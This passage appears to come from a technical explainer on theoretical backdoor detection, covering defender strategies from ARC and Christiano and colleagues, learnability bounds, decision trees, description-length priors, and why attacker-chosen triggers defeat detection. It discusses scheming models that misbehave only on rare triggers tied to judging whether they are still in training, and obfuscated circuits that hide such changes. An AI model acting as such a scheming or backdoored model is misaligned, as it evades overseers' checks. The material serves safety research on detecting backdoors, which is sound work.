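The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the given function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with new samples and reports a trigger if most predictions disagree with the given function. Each sample is small enough to have at least a four-in-five chance of containing no altered input. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. The proof then limits the probability of error to about 1.5%, but it gives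 no useful limit when ε is one in a thousand.

ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a trillion-parameter model, f and f* would therefore have to differ on far fewer than one input in a trillion. ARC considers a small ε reasonable for a scheming model, because frequent misbehavior would show up in training and be removed.

Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with limited time. They prove that a class is defendable in polynomial time if it is learnable in polynomial time. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than chance for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can change a circuit's output at a single input and then scramble the circuit so that the defender can't detect the change. ARC considers such a precise construction unlikely to arise in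 ordinary training, but points out that trained networks are already hard to understand.

Decision trees, which test one bit at a time until they reach an answer, are much easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely. If f reaches its answer at the trigger after a tests and f* after b, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same results as the trigger on those tests. Such inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(a + b)) of all inputs. If the trees disagree on at most a fraction ε = 2^(−60) of inputs, a + b must be at least 60, so one of the trees makes at least 30 tests on the trigger. A tree with 1,000 possible endpoints makes 30 or more tests on at most one random input in a million. The defender can therefore just check whether the given input requires an unusually large number of tests.

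Here, a rare trigger requires visible complexity, but a frozen flag doesn't, because a tree can isolate it with one test. The theorem excludes frozen flags by requiring all inputs to be equally likely. Boolean formulas can also hide a rare trigger. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, even though every step inside it receives each combination of values with probability at least 1/8.

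None of these results covers a trigger that never occurs in training. In the game, the trigger is drawn from the same distribution as the defender's samples, so it is rare but still within that distribution's support. The guarantee for the learned predictions is an average over that distribution and does not apply to inputs outside it.

Another strategy in the paper's appendix comes closer to the argument about added clauses. The defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

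P(h) · e^(−t·dist(h, g)),

where g is the given function, dist is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, t is a chosen constant, and P is any prior over functions. The defender reports a trigger if h and g disagree on the given input. If the trigger is off-support, functions that differ only there are at distance zero, so P alone determines their odds. A description-length prior would then favor the function without the clause by 2^m, even if training had produced the one with it. The defender could therefore benefit from simplicity without assuming that training favors simple functions. The clause would still have to make the program longer in the chosen language, and drawing functions from such a prior is far beyond current methods for large networks.

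### Typical triggers and worst-case triggers

The results on detection depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the functions differ. Either function could then be the original, so no defender could do better than chance.

ARC says its analogy with scheming is flawed because a scheming model's trigger is not random, but depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. ARC also expects that learning new models from scratch could reproduce the problem that led to scheming. If the new models respond to the trigger as the old one did, a majority vote among them will not reveal it.

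The argument about added clauses has a similar gap. Suppose a clause takes 10 bits for the instruction "if this pattern appears, reverse the answer" and 30 bits to specify a pattern of 30 frozen flags. If someone chooses a pattern without looking at the network, the odds that the network has a clause for it are 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. But as with exceptions in seven-bit functions, the number of possible patterns offsets the low odds of each one. There are 2^30 patterns, so the odds that the network has a clause for at least one of them are about 2^(−10), or one in a thousand. Using a longer pattern would not reduce this figure.

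As with the trigger phrases described earlier, a tester who tries random patterns is unlikely to find such a trigger, but an attacker who can inspect the network might find it by searching. A scheming model would not need to search, because it would already represent the difference it responds to.
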